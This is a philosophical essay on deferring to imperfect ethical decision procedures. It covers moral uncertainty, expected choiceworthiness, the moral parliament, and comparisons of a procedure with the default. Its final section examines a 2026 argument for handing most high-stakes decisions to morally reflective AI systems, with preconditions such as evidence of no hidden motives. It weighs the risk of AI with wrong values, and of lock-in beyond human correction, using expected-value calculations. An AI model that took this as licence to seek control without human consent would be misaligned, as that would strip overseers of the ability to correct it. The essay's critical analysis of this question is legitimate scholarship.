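# Ethical decision procedures good enough to defer to

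## Decision procedures and complete ethical theories

An ethical decision procedure is a method, person or institution that takes in a choice and returns a decision. Examples include parliaments, courts, hospital ethics committees and one person's habit of keeping promises. An ethical theory, by contrast, states what makes acts right or wrong. Nobody has an ethical theory that covers everything and that most other people have good reason to accept, but people and institutions still have to make ethical choices. Philosophers therefore ask whether it can be sensible to let a procedure with known faults make them. One candidate is the judgment of future human society, whose members will have had longer to think than anyone alive now.

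A legislature might have to decide whether to permit insect farming, which would kill enormous numbers of insects. Nobody is sure that insects can suffer, or how much their suffering would matter if they could. If insects have no moral standing, meaning that nothing done to them matters for their own sake, the farms are little more than a cheap source of protein. If insects do have moral standing, the legislature may be permitting a very great wrong.

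A complete ethical theory would answer the moral part of this question. It would specify which features give a creature moral standing, how heavily that creature's interests weigh against cheap food, and, once biologists had supplied the facts about insect nervous systems, which of the bills before the legislature is best. A decision procedure gives a cruder answer. Legislators debate and vote, which settles by a certain date whether the farms open. The winning side may still be wrong, and its members need not agree on their reasons.

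### The standard and the method

A criterion of rightness is a statement of what makes acts right or outcomes good, whether or not anyone can apply it. Philosophers learned how much a criterion can differ from a decision procedure mostly by arguing about act utilitarianism. On that theory, an act is right if and only if it contributes at least as much to good states of affairs as any alternative would.

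Critics complained that nobody could live by this. A passer-by who stops to compare the consequences of saving a drowning man with those of walking on has, in effect, already failed to save him. Comparing consequences is also an act, so an agent choosing between A and B who considers calculating has a third option, C, and must ask whether C is best. Asking that is a fourth option, D, and so on without end. The philosopher Richard Brandt added the example of a Frenchman living in wartime England, where the government has asked everyone to save fuel by keeping rooms at 50°F or below. The Frenchman expects nearly all the English to comply and reasons that one warm room will not lose the war. He concludes that he should heat his room to 70°F, though the war would be lost if everybody reasoned this way.

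Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, held that complaints of this kind fail because they confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. A Polish version, Bales (1973), *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, works through the cases, which show at most that one method, estimating and comparing the probable consequences of every alternative, is impractical or self-defeating. The right acts could still be exactly those with the best consequences, even if trying to calculate which ones they are is a poor way of getting them done. Bales admits he does not know what an act utilitarian should do instead in every case. That criterion alone does not logically exclude drawing lots, following rules without exception or consulting a horoscope, but he advises looking at what has worked in similar situations before.

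People want an ethical theory to help them make decisions, and Bales argues that it can do so even when they can't stop to apply it. Someone in a burning building who stopped to work out from Newton's laws whether a jump would be fatal would die in the flames, but nobody infers that Newton's laws are no help in coping with the world. A true ethical criterion could help indirectly, as a measure of how well rules and public policies work. A rule works if its acceptance leads people to do more of the acts that are right by that criterion.

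This reply is awkward for anyone who lacks a criterion of rightness. As Bales also observes, calling a procedure workable presupposes some account of rightness, since a workable procedure is one that finds the right acts. A legislature that admits it doesn't know what makes acts right therefore seems to have no standard for judging procedures. The case for trusting an imperfect procedure depends on whether a partial and uncertain grasp of the criterion is enough to judge procedures by.

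In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, Railton (1984) took the separation further. Under subjective consequentialism, people should work out which available act would do the most good and then try to do it. Objective consequentialism is only a criterion, under which the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the agent arrives at it. Railton imagines an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people do not follow a Kantian morality. Consequentialists in that world would have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory, but consequentialism would still be true. Some philosophers object that people must always be able to recognise a moral theory as true and teach it openly without violating it. Railton thinks this begs the question, because it exempts adopting and teaching a theory from being judged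 by their consequences.

A reader who is not a consequentialist may find that reply unconvincing. A democrat may think, for instance, that citizens have a right to vote whatever the results. Still, Railton's more modest claim, that it is an empirical question which ways of deciding to use and when, requires only that results matter a good deal.

Hare (1978), *Moral Conflicts*, places both elements within a single mind. Hare imagines an archangel with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who examines each new situation and makes a judgment as specific as the situation requires. He calls this critical thinking. The "prole", a name taken from Orwell, is the opposite extreme: he cannot think critically and lives by simple principles picked up from other people. In Hare's view, everyone is part archangel and part prole. The right act is whatever the archangel would pronounce right, and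 simple principles give the rest of us a "working approximation" to it.

Trying to think like the archangel is risky for people, partly because they have little time and, under pressure, tend to reason toward the answer they want. They can easily persuade themselves that a convenient lie does a lot of good and harms others very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* illustrates the point with adultery. A principle permitting adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway might do more good than a flat prohibition if people really followed it. But accepting that principle could well do less good, because many would-be adulterers would readily convince themselves that the marriage in question was breaking up anyway.

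Bernard Williams thought that nobody could keep the two levels together. He argued that someone's hatred of killing an innocent man shapes how he sees the situation, so he cannot at the same time see that hatred as a mere device for producing good outcomes. Mixed feelings alone would not have troubled Hare, who thought a well-brought-up person should feel guilty even about a lie that he ought to tell. But Williams's objection still has force against a single person who both chooses the rules and applies them, though less when those jobs are split, as when a parliament writes a statute and a judge follows it.

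### What completeness demands

A complete ethical theory must first of all cover every case, including cases nobody has yet faced. Existing theories fall short of this. DeGrazia (2023), in *Leveraging a Sturdy Norm*, asks what Kant's principle of treating human beings as ends in themselves and never merely as means implies about which patients an emergency department should treat first: those who arrived earlier, those in greater need, or those more likely to benefit. The principle is too abstract to yield an answer, even for someone certain that it is true.

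It must also rank all the options. For any two options A and B, either A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A. A full ranking is needed, rather than just the name of the best option, because the best option is often unavailable. If a ban on insect farming cannot pass, the legislature needs to know whether strict licensing is better than a small pilot scheme.

A moral theory can be logically complete without ranking everything. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* defines a moral theory as "a maximally consistent conjunction of propositions about moral facts". Roughly, for every moral proposition, the theory contains either that proposition or its denial, and never both. Such a theory leaves no question open, but it could consistently deny that A is at least as good as B and also deny that B is at least as good as A. A and B would then be incomparable, and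 the ranking would have a gap. If some goods are in fact incomparable, no correct theory ranks everything, so even the archangel could not have one that does.

Correctness is harder to achieve than completeness. The rule that everything is permitted and all options are equally good covers every case and ranks every option, but it is absurd. Suppose there were only twenty yes-or-no moral questions, none settled by the others. There would be 2^20 consistent ways to answer them all, more than a million, and at most one would be entirely correct. So the fact that a procedure answers every moral question is no evidence that it answers them well.

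### Procedures that are sometimes silent or wrong

An incomplete or fallible procedure can still be useful. Hare gives the example of seat belts. Suppose that they reduce the risk of injury in 95 percent of severe collisions and increase it in the other 5 percent, say because the driver would otherwise have been thrown clear of a burning car. It is still rational to wear one. Rejecting the rule of wearing a seat belt because of the burning car would be a mistake, and Hare thought that philosophers constantly make this mistake when they test principles against bizarre cases.

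However, these percentages are enough to decide whether to wear the belt only if the stakes are roughly equal in each collision. Suppose the belt prevents one unit of injury in each collision where it helps and adds s units in each one where it hurts. Over a hundred collisions it prevents 95 units and adds 5s, so it stops being worth wearing once s passes 19. Railton similarly argues that we can choose between moral dispositions by how often they lead to right acts only when about the same amount of good is at stake each time. He recommends a habit of helping quickly in emergencies, knowing that it will sometimes lead to a worse act than deliberation would have. An ethics panel with an excellent record on hospital cases could do far more harm than good if its rare errors were on questions like insect farming, where the number of possible victims is huge.

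Other procedures give no answer in some cases. Zarri, in *How to Know What Should Be So*, proposes comparing all the viable ethical theories and following them where a great majority agree. Zarri argues that if one of the theories is true, a verdict that most of them share is probably correct. Where they disagree, the method gives no guidance. Counting theories is less reliable than it seems, because they are not independent of one another and a philosopher could change the result by splitting utilitarianism into six varieties. The theories also disagree about insects. On Zarri's own descriptions, preference utilitarianism gives non-sentient beings no moral status of their own, while ideal utilitarianism may count all living things as good in themselves. A method that settles only the easy cases is still worth having, provided that people notice when it gives no answer and have some other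 way of deciding.

DeGrazia goes further and claims that good ethical argument rarely needs a theory. Experts do not agree on one, a theory can fail to settle the case at hand, and the people one hopes to persuade may hold a different one. Good arguments instead start from a "sturdy norm", a principle, goal or judgment about a case that people already hold with confidence, and add a new idea or new facts that lead to an unexpected conclusion. Peter Singer began from the principle that we should prevent something bad when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally important, added that his readers could save lives with money they would hardly miss, and concluded that they were obliged to give it. Tom Regan did apply a theory of animal rights when he called for the abolition of animal farming, but DeGrazia was impressed by how Regan used judgments about cases to support that theory.

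DeGrazia argues that this works because people have better grounds for some particular moral judgments than for any theory. It is much more obvious that no legal system should permit slavery than that Kant was right, just as people can be sure there is a laptop on their lap without knowing which theory of perception is correct. The five publications DeGrazia analyses were chosen for their argumentative power, so they illustrate how such argument can go but are weak evidence of how often it goes that way. DeGrazia's point about confidence does not depend on them, and it seems right. It also eases the problem that Bales's remark created, since a few judgments that nearly everyone has good reason to trust can serve as a check on a procedure. For example, people could tell without a theory that a panel that approved of slavery had failed.

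Hare would have objected to relying on intuitions. He held that they come from our upbringing, so appealing to them is circular when that upbringing is itself in question. He also thought that if a case is described in enough detail, some prejudice can always be found to support any answer. DeGrazia's safeguard is to rely only on judgments that do not appear to result from self-interest or some other known source of bias. This excludes many prejudices, but the test is harder to apply honestly in a society where people want cheap protein. The sturdy norms also give the legislature only partial guidance on insects. Most people accept that it is wrong to inflict great suffering for a small gain, so good evidence that insects feel pain would go far towards settling the vote. But if the evidence leaves a one-in-twenty chance that they do, no equally sturdy norm determines how much that chance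 should count.

### Advice, deference and handover

Suppose the legislature appoints a panel of biologists and ethicists. For legislators, taking advice is reading the panel's report, weighing its reasons and voting on their own assessment of them. Deference is adopting the panel's judgment because it is the panel's, without checking the reasons for it. Handover is passing a law that gives the panel the power to license or forbid the farms.

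Legislators who defer to the panel on every vote can stop at any time. Once they hand control to the panel, their beliefs about a particular farm no longer affect whether it opens, unless they take the power back. They may also hand over control without deferring, as a losing litigant obeys a court while thinking its judgment mistaken. So if the panel is wiser than the legislature, that is a reason to listen to it, and perhaps to defer, but not enough to justify giving up control.

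Hare leaves room for deference. He says we need critical thinking to select our everyday principles, but where our own is not up to it, we can rely on that of people we trust to be able to do it. Choosing those people still takes our own judgment. Railton runs into this difficulty when he asks how anyone could tell which things are valuable in themselves. He answers that we should give more weight to the views of rational, well-informed and widely experienced people. Worse yet, he says, the best we can do is give more weight to those *we think* come closer to that description.

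One motive for deferring is moral uncertainty, which means having some credence in each of several conflicting ethical theories. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor, J, who knows exactly what her money would achieve at each of two kinds of charity. She has 40 percent credence in a theory on which helping future generations is by far the best use of the money, with global health next, but she also takes a rival theory seriously. More facts about the charities would not remove her doubt. The legislators are worse off, because they are unsure both whether insects feel pain and how much such pain would matter. Research on insect nerves can help only with the first question.

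Whether it is wise to hand control to a decision procedure also depends on what would happen otherwise, and this default is easy to misdescribe. Without a panel, the legislature might hold a careful vote of its own, pass whatever bill the farming companies drafted, or pass nothing, in which case the farms would open because no law forbids them. A panel may look poor compared with the careful vote but excellent compared with the companies' bill.

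Deferring to a decision procedure could also lead to lock-in, a state in which nobody can any longer replace a set of values or decision makers. An ordinary statute empowering the panel would not produce lock-in, because the next legislature could repeal it, but a constitutional clause that nobody had the power to amend might. Lock-in differs from irreversible harm. The insects killed in the first year stay dead under either arrangement, but under the statute the killing can stop. If the panel is wrong about insects, the damage can end after ten years if somebody can then overrule it, but may continue indefinitely if nobody can replace the panel.

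When, then, does a procedure weaker than a complete ethical theory deserve control? And is future human society such a procedure?

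## Comparing a procedure with the default

The simplest argument for giving control to an imperfect procedure runs as follows:

1. Control should pass to a procedure if it would do better than the default.
2. This procedure would do better than the default.
3. So control should pass to it.

This argument is appealing largely because stating it doesn't require a complete ethical theory. A panel that misjudges a fifth of all insect farms might still deserve the power to license them if the alternative is a law that the farming companies drafted. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

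Some people resist premise 1 because it seems irresponsible to pick an option while knowing that a better one exists. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord 2018) describes a case in which doing so is responsible. Susan, a doctor, has one dose of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. If Anne gets the whole dose, she will live with 50 units of welfare. If Charlotte gets it, she will live with 100. If Susan splits it, they will each live with 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a person's. If it counts for nothing, giving Anne the whole dose is best, by 50 to 49. If it counts fully, giving Charlotte the whole dose is best, by 100 to 98. Either way, Susan knows that splitting is not the best option. She should split the dose anyway, because each alternative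 has an even chance of being a terrible mistake, while splitting is at worst slightly wrong.

Premise 1 does have a flaw, though. A procedure can do better than the default and worse than something else that is equally available. If a differently composed panel would license farms more wisely, the fact that the present panel beats the companies' law is no reason to choose the present panel. Premise 1 is plausible only if the procedure beats every option that is really open, and the default is just one of those. (Even then some people will object that power needs a legitimate source as well as good results.)

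Premise 2 raises a harder problem, because "better" has to mean better by some standard.

### Ranking two options without the best one

The economist Sen (2008) argues in his lecture *The Idea of Justice* that people can rank two societies without knowing what a perfectly just society would be like. Nobody has to identify the perfect picture to judge a Picasso against a Dali, and knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world doesn't help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. Similarly, more than 40 million people in the United States had no medical insurance when Sen was speaking. A United States that fixed this and kept all its other problems would not be perfectly just, but it would plainly be more just. People who campaigned against slavery in the eighteenth century didn't need a plan for ending every other injustice of their time.

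Sen also denies that a description of the perfect society would let us rank real societies by their distance from it. Societies depart from the ideal in different ways. One might restrict speech while another leaves some people destitute, and a description of a society with neither fault doesn't tell us how to weigh the two faults against each other.

In *Just and Juster*, Estlund (2016) agrees that for choosing among real alternatives, it would be enough to order them as if they lay on a line from less just to more just. People could then also pursue "expected justice", justice weighted by the probability of achieving it. But this takes more than an order, because nobody can work out whether a 60 percent chance of a good law is worth a 40 percent chance of a bad one without some idea of how far apart the laws are in justice.

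Sen's argument is convincing up to a point, but he chose convenient examples. A reviewer in La Vie des idées points out that everyone knows what it means for one mountain to be taller than another, whereas much of the disagreement about justice is over what to measure, which might be liberty or collective happiness. Hinsch (2011) similarly thinks that Sen overstates the contrast and that nobody can understand comparative justice on its own. These complaints are fair. A legislature that doesn't know the best possible way to regulate farms can still compare a panel with the companies' law, but only if it has some measure of better and worse.

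### Improvements that lead away from the best

Even if we have a measure, someone who always takes the better of two options may end up far from the best one. Gaus (2018), replying to critics of his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, gives an example. A society has to organise the supply of public and private goods, incomes and employment. It can run each of these four by a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which makes 3^4 = 81 possible societies. At present a bureaucracy provides public goods and markets do the rest, and a democratic socialist gives this society 50 for justice. Their ideal, which scores 100, has a market in private goods and votes on everything else.

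One reform is to put public goods to a vote. This makes the society more like the ideal, but while markets still set incomes the rich may come to control the voting, and justice falls to 40. Another reform, letting officials set incomes, raises justice to 60 but takes the society further from the ideal, since it now has a powerful class of experts where there should be self-government. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice". He argues that it becomes almost certain to arise as the number of institutions grows and the justice of each depends more on the others.

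Sen admits that a series of improvements need not end at the best society. He says we can be sure that pairwise comparisons will identify a best option only if the ranking is complete and consistent over a finite number of options. Gaus's problem is different because it arises even when the ranking is complete. The socialist can score all the nearby societies, but the society can only change a little at a time, and every small step towards the ideal might make it worse.

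Defenders of ideals take this as a reason to have an ideal. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a reply on the academic blog Crooked Timber, describes a case in which society could become more just in the long run only if one generation made sacrifices for later ones. The reply concludes that even practical theorising needs an account of perfect justice. It is hard to see how anyone could justify asking for such a sacrifice without some idea of what it would achieve.

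Gaus draws nearly the opposite lesson. If people know so little about how a society two steps away would work, they can't know that the ideal, which is even further away, scores 100. He expects that a society that got close to its ideal would almost certainly change its mind about that ideal. As the Niskanen Center describes his view, Sen is more right than wrong, because going downhill makes life worse for some people now in the hope of a benefit that may never come.

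Which policy does better depends on how often improvers get stuck and how badly. *Pursuing social progress* (Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens 2026) reports simulations in which two kinds of agent moved through many artificial sets of possible societies. "Problem-solvers" made whatever improvement was at hand, while the other agents headed for the ideal. When both could move freely and knew everything about the possibilities, the agents who aimed at the ideal always reached it. The problem-solvers failed to reach it in a significant majority of cases, and on average they stopped notably short. With obstacles added, the agents who aimed at the ideal still reached it more often than the problem-solvers, but they too failed at a substantial rate, and even those that succeeded could suffer heavy losses on the way. In both experiments the agents knew where the ideal was, which Gaus doubts that real people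 can know. The simulations therefore give some idea of how much worse short-sighted agents do when others could have seen further, but they don't show that anyone can see that far.

Handing control to a panel also differs from adopting a reform. A licensing rule that is better than no rule can leave a legislature stuck, because every small amendment might make it worse. A panel keeps making choices, and a good one could accept a temporary loss to reach something better. This means that a panel's first ten decisions are a poor basis for comparison if it will make thousands. It also means that if handing control to this panel would prevent a better handover later, that loss should count against the panel.

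### Judging a procedure without the missing theory

If nobody has a complete ethical theory, it is unclear how anyone can judge that the procedure beats the default. Bales's remark about workable procedures raised this circularity, and DeGrazia's sturdy norms only partly remove it. We can use them to rule out a panel that approves of slavery, but not to rank two decent panels.

A more general answer is to use several theories at once. MacAskill and Ord imagine Jane, who is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She is fairly confident that animal welfare has no moral value, in which case the dishes are equally good choices. But she also finds it plausible that animal welfare matters, in which case the risotto is better. She should order the risotto, without having to decide which view is true. MacAskill and Ord call this principle Dominance. An option's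 "choiceworthiness" is the strength of the reasons in favour of it. If one option is more choiceworthy than another on some of the theories a person finds credible, and equally choiceworthy on the rest, it is the more appropriate choice.

The same reasoning can support a procedure. Imagine someone who divides her credence among theories A, B and C. She can leave the default in place, hand control to the procedure, or do whatever theory A recommends. The scores are invented.

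| Option | Theory A (credence 0.5) | Theory B (credence 0.3) | Theory C (credence 0.2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Procedure | 40 | 35 | 30 | 36.5 |
| Maximising A | 100 | 5 | −20 | 47.5 |

The procedure beats the default on every theory. To conclude this, a person only needs to know how each theory ranks the two options. Multiplying all of theory A's scores by a thousand, or replacing them with any other numbers in the same order, wouldn't change the result. So premise 2 can be true, and she can have good reason to believe it, even if she has no idea which theory is correct. I think this answers the charge of circularity.

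However, Dominance only works if all the theories agree, and the more theories people take seriously, the more likely it is that one of them will favour the default. Some theories, for instance, put great value on citizens governing themselves and could favour the default even if its laws are worse. The theories under consideration could also all be false and share a mistake. Finally, the scores depend on predictions. The procedure can only score 40 on Theory A once someone has worked out what it would decide, and no ethical theory will settle that factual question.

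Dominance also cannot rank maximising A against the procedure, because maximising A is much better on theory A and worse on B and C. This is the most interesting comparison in the table.

### Expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and Ord handle such disagreements by treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each option, they multiply its choiceworthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

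It can be reasonable to give probabilities to moral theories even though a moral theory, if true, is presumably true of necessity. The same is true of mathematical claims. The thousandth digit of pi either must be a 7 or can't be, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should be willing to pay up to a dollar for a bet that returns ten if it is. MacAskill and Ord also describe Sophie, who is sure that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what it takes to be a person. It seems absurd that it might be extremely important for her to find out which before ordering dinner, as it could be if the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules.

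Applied to the table, this rule gives the procedure 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 35 + 0.2 × 30 = 36.5. Maximising A gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × (−20) = 47.5. So she should keep control and do what theory A recommends, even though the procedure beats the default on every theory she finds credible. This is a numerical example of the flaw in premise 1.

The verdict depends on how confident she is in A. Let p be her credence in A, and keep B and C in the ratio 3 to 2. The procedure's expected score is then 33 + 7p, and the expected score of maximising A is 105p − 5. The procedure has the higher expected score when p is below 38/98, or about 0.39. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in A, for example, should expect 35.1 from the procedure and only 26.5 from following the theory. This gives people who are less sure of their moral views more reason to consider handing over control. A person who overestimates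 her own moral judgment will set p too high, so she will conclude that she doesn't need the procedure even though her arithmetic is correct.

All of these figures, unlike the dominance verdict, require scores to be comparable between theories. Maximising A is 60 points better than the procedure on theory A, 30 points worse on B and 50 points worse on C. Weighted by credence, it gains 30 points on A and loses 19 on the other two. If a point on theory A's scale is worth less than 19/30 (about 0.63) of a point on the other two scales, the loss is larger and the procedure does better. Only the sizes of the gaps have to be comparable, because adding a thousand to every score on theory A would raise all three options equally and leave the gaps between them the same.

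MacAskill and Ord accept that such comparisons are sometimes impossible. Comparison seems easy when two theories differ on a single point. For example, utilitarianism and a theory that counts everyone's wellbeing except Richard Nixon's agree about everybody else, so we know exactly how the value of a happy neighbour on one compares with its value on the other. The legislature's dispute about insects could be like this, if its members agree on how much human welfare matters and disagree only about whether to count insects as well. But there seems to be no plausible way to compare a theory that aims at the greatest total happiness with one that aims at the highest average. The rule doesn't apply in such cases, or when a theory ranks options without specifying how much better one is than another.

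Another difficulty is fanaticism, where a theory with very high stakes determines the result despite a tiny credence. In another of MacAskill and Ord's cases, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99 percent credence in utilitarianism, on which he should obviously lie, and 1 percent in an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. The infinite loss outweighs everything else, so under the rule he must let the ten people die. If he also has some credence in a view on which it is infinitely wrong not to save them, both options risk an infinitely bad result, and the rule gives no recommendation. Finite scores can cause similar trouble. If the person in the table had a credence of one in a thousand in a theory on which handing over control scores −100,000, that theory alone would take 100 points off the procedure's score.

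MacAskill and Ord mainly reply that the same problem arises for uncertainty about facts. A person should have some credence that going to church is the only way into an infinitely good heaven, and nobody has a fully satisfactory account of how to handle that either. This is a good defence of treating moral and factual uncertainty alike, but it leaves the legislature without a decision.

### The moral parliament

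Simpler rules avoid comparing scores but have worse problems. If she follows the theory in which she has most credence, she maximises A. But splitting a theory can change the result, just as it can when Zarri counts theories. If she divides A into two versions that agree about this choice and gives each 0.25, B becomes the theory in which she has most credence, and B favours the procedure. She might instead pick the option most likely to be best, but here the two options tie, because maximising A is best on theory A, which has credence 0.5, and the procedure is best on B and C, which have 0.5 between them.

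Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, describes a different idea, which grew out of work with Toby Ord. Each moral theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the theory's probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and a person should do whatever the parliament decides. Someone who is 90 percent confident in egoism and 10 percent in total utilitarianism would live mostly for herself. But the utilitarian delegates could give way on most issues in exchange for the one they care about most, so she might donate part of her income to research on preventing human extinction. Under simple majority rule, delegates for a theory with 51 percent of the seats could ignore everyone else. To prevent this, Bostrom has the delegates believe that each option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes, although the parliament actually always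 chooses the option with the most votes.

With a hundred delegates, the example in the table ends in deadlock. The 50 who represent theory A want to maximise A, while the 30 for B and 20 for C want the procedure. A's delegates expect a coin toss to break the tie, which would give them either 100 or 40, an average of 70, so they won't accept the procedure without concessions on another issue. If this is the only issue before the parliament, there is nothing to trade. Bostrom calls the model a metaphor and says it is somewhat underdetermined.

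The Happier Lives Institute paper on the property rights approach discusses a more exact version, due to Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, which uses the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. It selects an agreement that improves on what each side would get if the talks failed, and it gives more leverage to theories with more credence. Scores don't have to be comparable between theories, but the method needs an assumption about what happens if the talks fail, and that assumption can decide the result.

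In the example, suppose that the default stays in place if talks fail, so each side gets 10. The delegates for B and C will then refuse to maximise A, which gives B 5 and C −20. The procedure gives everyone more than 10, so the delegates will choose it if those are the only two options. Suppose instead that, if talks fail, a delegate drawn at random decides. A's delegates expect 70 from that, B's expect 20 and C's expect 5. A's delegates will refuse the procedure because it gives them only 40, and B's and C's will refuse to maximise A, so no agreement is possible.

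Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear which of these assumptions is right, because imaginary delegates have no real fallback. They tentatively prefer to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The Happier Lives Institute paper gives others a reason to hesitate. J, the donor who is 60 percent confident in a theory that favours global health and 40 percent confident in one that favours future generations, might think that, on each theory, its preferred charity does five times as much good per dollar as the other's. If she gives h percent of her money to health, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8h, which is highest when h is 100, so maximising it means giving nothing to future generations. Many people would find a 60–40 split more reasonable.

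### Which default?

Real decisions have a default. One common default is present politics, with its lobbying and compromise, as in the example of the companies' bill. Another is one's own judgment, as in the example of the careful vote, where whoever has the power now keeps it and decides as carefully as possible. The default could also be delay, in which case the same question comes up again later. Or power might pass to the next-best procedure if the proposal fails.

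Suppose the insect panel has a 70 percent chance of success, worth 10, and a 30 percent chance of failure, worth −10. Its expected value is 4. If the alternative is present politics, which would open the farms on the companies' terms and is worth 1, the panel is clearly better. Careful legislators who decided for themselves might achieve 3, and the panel would still be better. But perhaps five more years of research on insect nerves would reduce the panel's chance of failure to 10 percent. Its expected value would rise to 8, and waiting would be worth 6 even after subtracting 2 for the harm done in the meantime. A more cautious panel might reject any farm that its members disagree about. If this turned the bad outcomes into useless ones, worth 0, that panel would be worth 7.

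The same panel scores higher than present politics and careful legislators, but lower than waiting and its cautious rival. An option should count in the comparison if somebody could really bring it about. Supporters of the handover will be tempted to compare it with politics as it is, and opponents with an alternative that exists only on paper. If the farming companies would use the five years to open farms that no later government would close, then waiting isn't worth 6. If no majority would vote for the cautious panel, its 7 is irrelevant to a legislator who must vote on the other panel tomorrow, though it may matter a great deal to whoever is drafting the bill.

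The default is also uncertain. People tend to imagine in vivid detail how a handover could go badly, while treating the present arrangement as fixed and tolerable. The companies' law might be harmless or a moral catastrophe, and any estimate of its value should account for both possibilities.

### Handing control to reflective AI systems

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) applies the beats-the-default argument to very large decisions. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, wrote it as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. The blogger proposes that people eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that think carefully about moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result, because such systems could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and quick enough to deal with fast technological change. Bentham's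 Bulldog grants that their conclusions might seem alien to us, but argues that the future is likely to be far from ideal anyway, so handover "must only beat the alternative".

The essay distinguishes three kinds of world. In an optimal world, someone has arranged things according to the right values. A compromise world follows a compromise among reasonable moral views. An unguided world follows no particular set of values, much like the present one. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world has less than a tenth of the value of a compromise world, and so less than a hundredth of the value of an optimal one. A successful handover probably leads to the optimal world if moral facts exist, and to the compromise world if they don't. Without a handover, we probably get the unguided world.

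One argument for such large gaps comes from population ethics. On totalism, the value of a population depends only on its total welfare. On critical-level theories, adding a happy person is good only if that person's welfare is above a certain level. If the most efficient way to produce welfare is to create vast numbers of barely happy beings, a world that is perfect on a critical-level theory might achieve about 1 percent of what is possible on totalism, and a world that is perfect on totalism might have negative value on the critical-level theory. The argument for a large gap between compromise and unguided worlds is that hardly anyone today uses resources to do the most good by any moral theory, and Bentham's Bulldog doesn't expect people to start.

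These are guesses, as the essay acknowledges, and it would take a separate argument to show how far society would really fall short of the best. It is also hard to put all three worlds on one scale. Someone who denies that there are moral facts is supposed to read "the right values" as "my values". But then my optimal world is probably not yours, and the figure of a tenth has to hold separately on each person's values. The compromise also shares the problems of the moral parliament. The essay suggests that, if there are no moral facts, the AI systems should decide as a parliament would if its seats reflected what people would believe after ideal reflection. For example, 50 percent of the seats might go to totalists, 20 percent to critical-level theorists and 30 percent to people with person-affecting views, on which the goal is to make people better off rather than to make more of them. Such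 a parliament would still need a rule for when the delegates can't agree.

Even if we accept the guesses, how much risk is worth taking depends on how bad a failed handover would be. We can value the default at 1 and a successful handover at 10, which is the smallest gap the essay allows between an unguided world and a compromise. If a failed handover is worth 0, and q is the chance of failure, handover has the higher expected value when 10(1 − q) > 1, so the chance of failure must be below 90 percent. If failure is worth −10, the condition becomes 10(1 − q) − 10q > 1, and the chance of failure must be below 45 percent.

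A better outcome from success justifies a higher chance of failure if failure gets no worse. With success at 100, failure at −10 and the default at 1, handover is better than the default up to a 90 percent chance of failure. But a system powerful enough to create a world worth 100 might also be able to create one worth −100, and then the limit is 49.5 percent. If failure is as bad as success is good, and the default is worth more than 0, a chance of failure above one half is never justified, however good success would be. So the case for handover depends at least as much on how bad failure would be as on how good success would be. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that giving control to AI systems with the wrong values would be extremely bad.

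The essay therefore sets six preconditions, which are meant to make failure unlikely:

- **Alignment:** there is strong evidence that the systems have no hidden motives, either from their behaviour when they could get away with misbehaving or from research on their inner workings.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** they want to find moral truths, sometimes hold views that people don't, and change their minds in response to evidence. Professional philosophers could help to assess this.
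- **No lock-in:** they remain willing to revise their values, unless they have some strong reason to think that they have found the correct ones.
- **Coherence:** their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which Bentham's Bulldog says was not yet true of AI systems in mid-2026.
- **Intelligence:** they are capable enough for the decisions in question, and immensely superior to people before they take over most decisions.
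- **Testing:** they have already made good decisions where less was at stake, such as running a company, and have advised people on more important ones for some time.

Ideally there would also be a legal process by which people could take control back, at least if the handover happens early.

These conditions make the argument stronger, but they also change the default. People who could build such systems could also ask them for advice and stay in charge. Bentham's Bulldog objects that a chess amateur with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves would only make them worse. People might also ignore the most important advice, since they seldom act on moral conclusions that are demanding or strange, such as that they should care about the suffering of wild animals. Both points have some force, though the chess analogy assumes a game in which everyone can see who won. Still, human government with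 excellent moral advice is surely a better default than the unguided world. If it is worth 5 on the earlier scale, handover is better only when the chance of failure is below 50 percent with failure at 0, or below 25 percent with failure at −10.

Commenters on the essay pressed the last point. One posted an AI-written critique arguing that there is no agreed benchmark for moral truth, so if philosophers can't agree about population ethics, nobody can design a test to confirm that an AI system has solved it. Bentham's Bulldog proposes first establishing that AI systems are good at philosophy and then asking them what is true. Agreement across theories could help, since people can recognise a decision that is better on every plausible theory without knowing which theory is right. But the essay expects the right answers to look "bizarre and alien" and the big gains to come from getting those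 answers right. The theories disagree on such questions, so agreement between them can't serve as a check.

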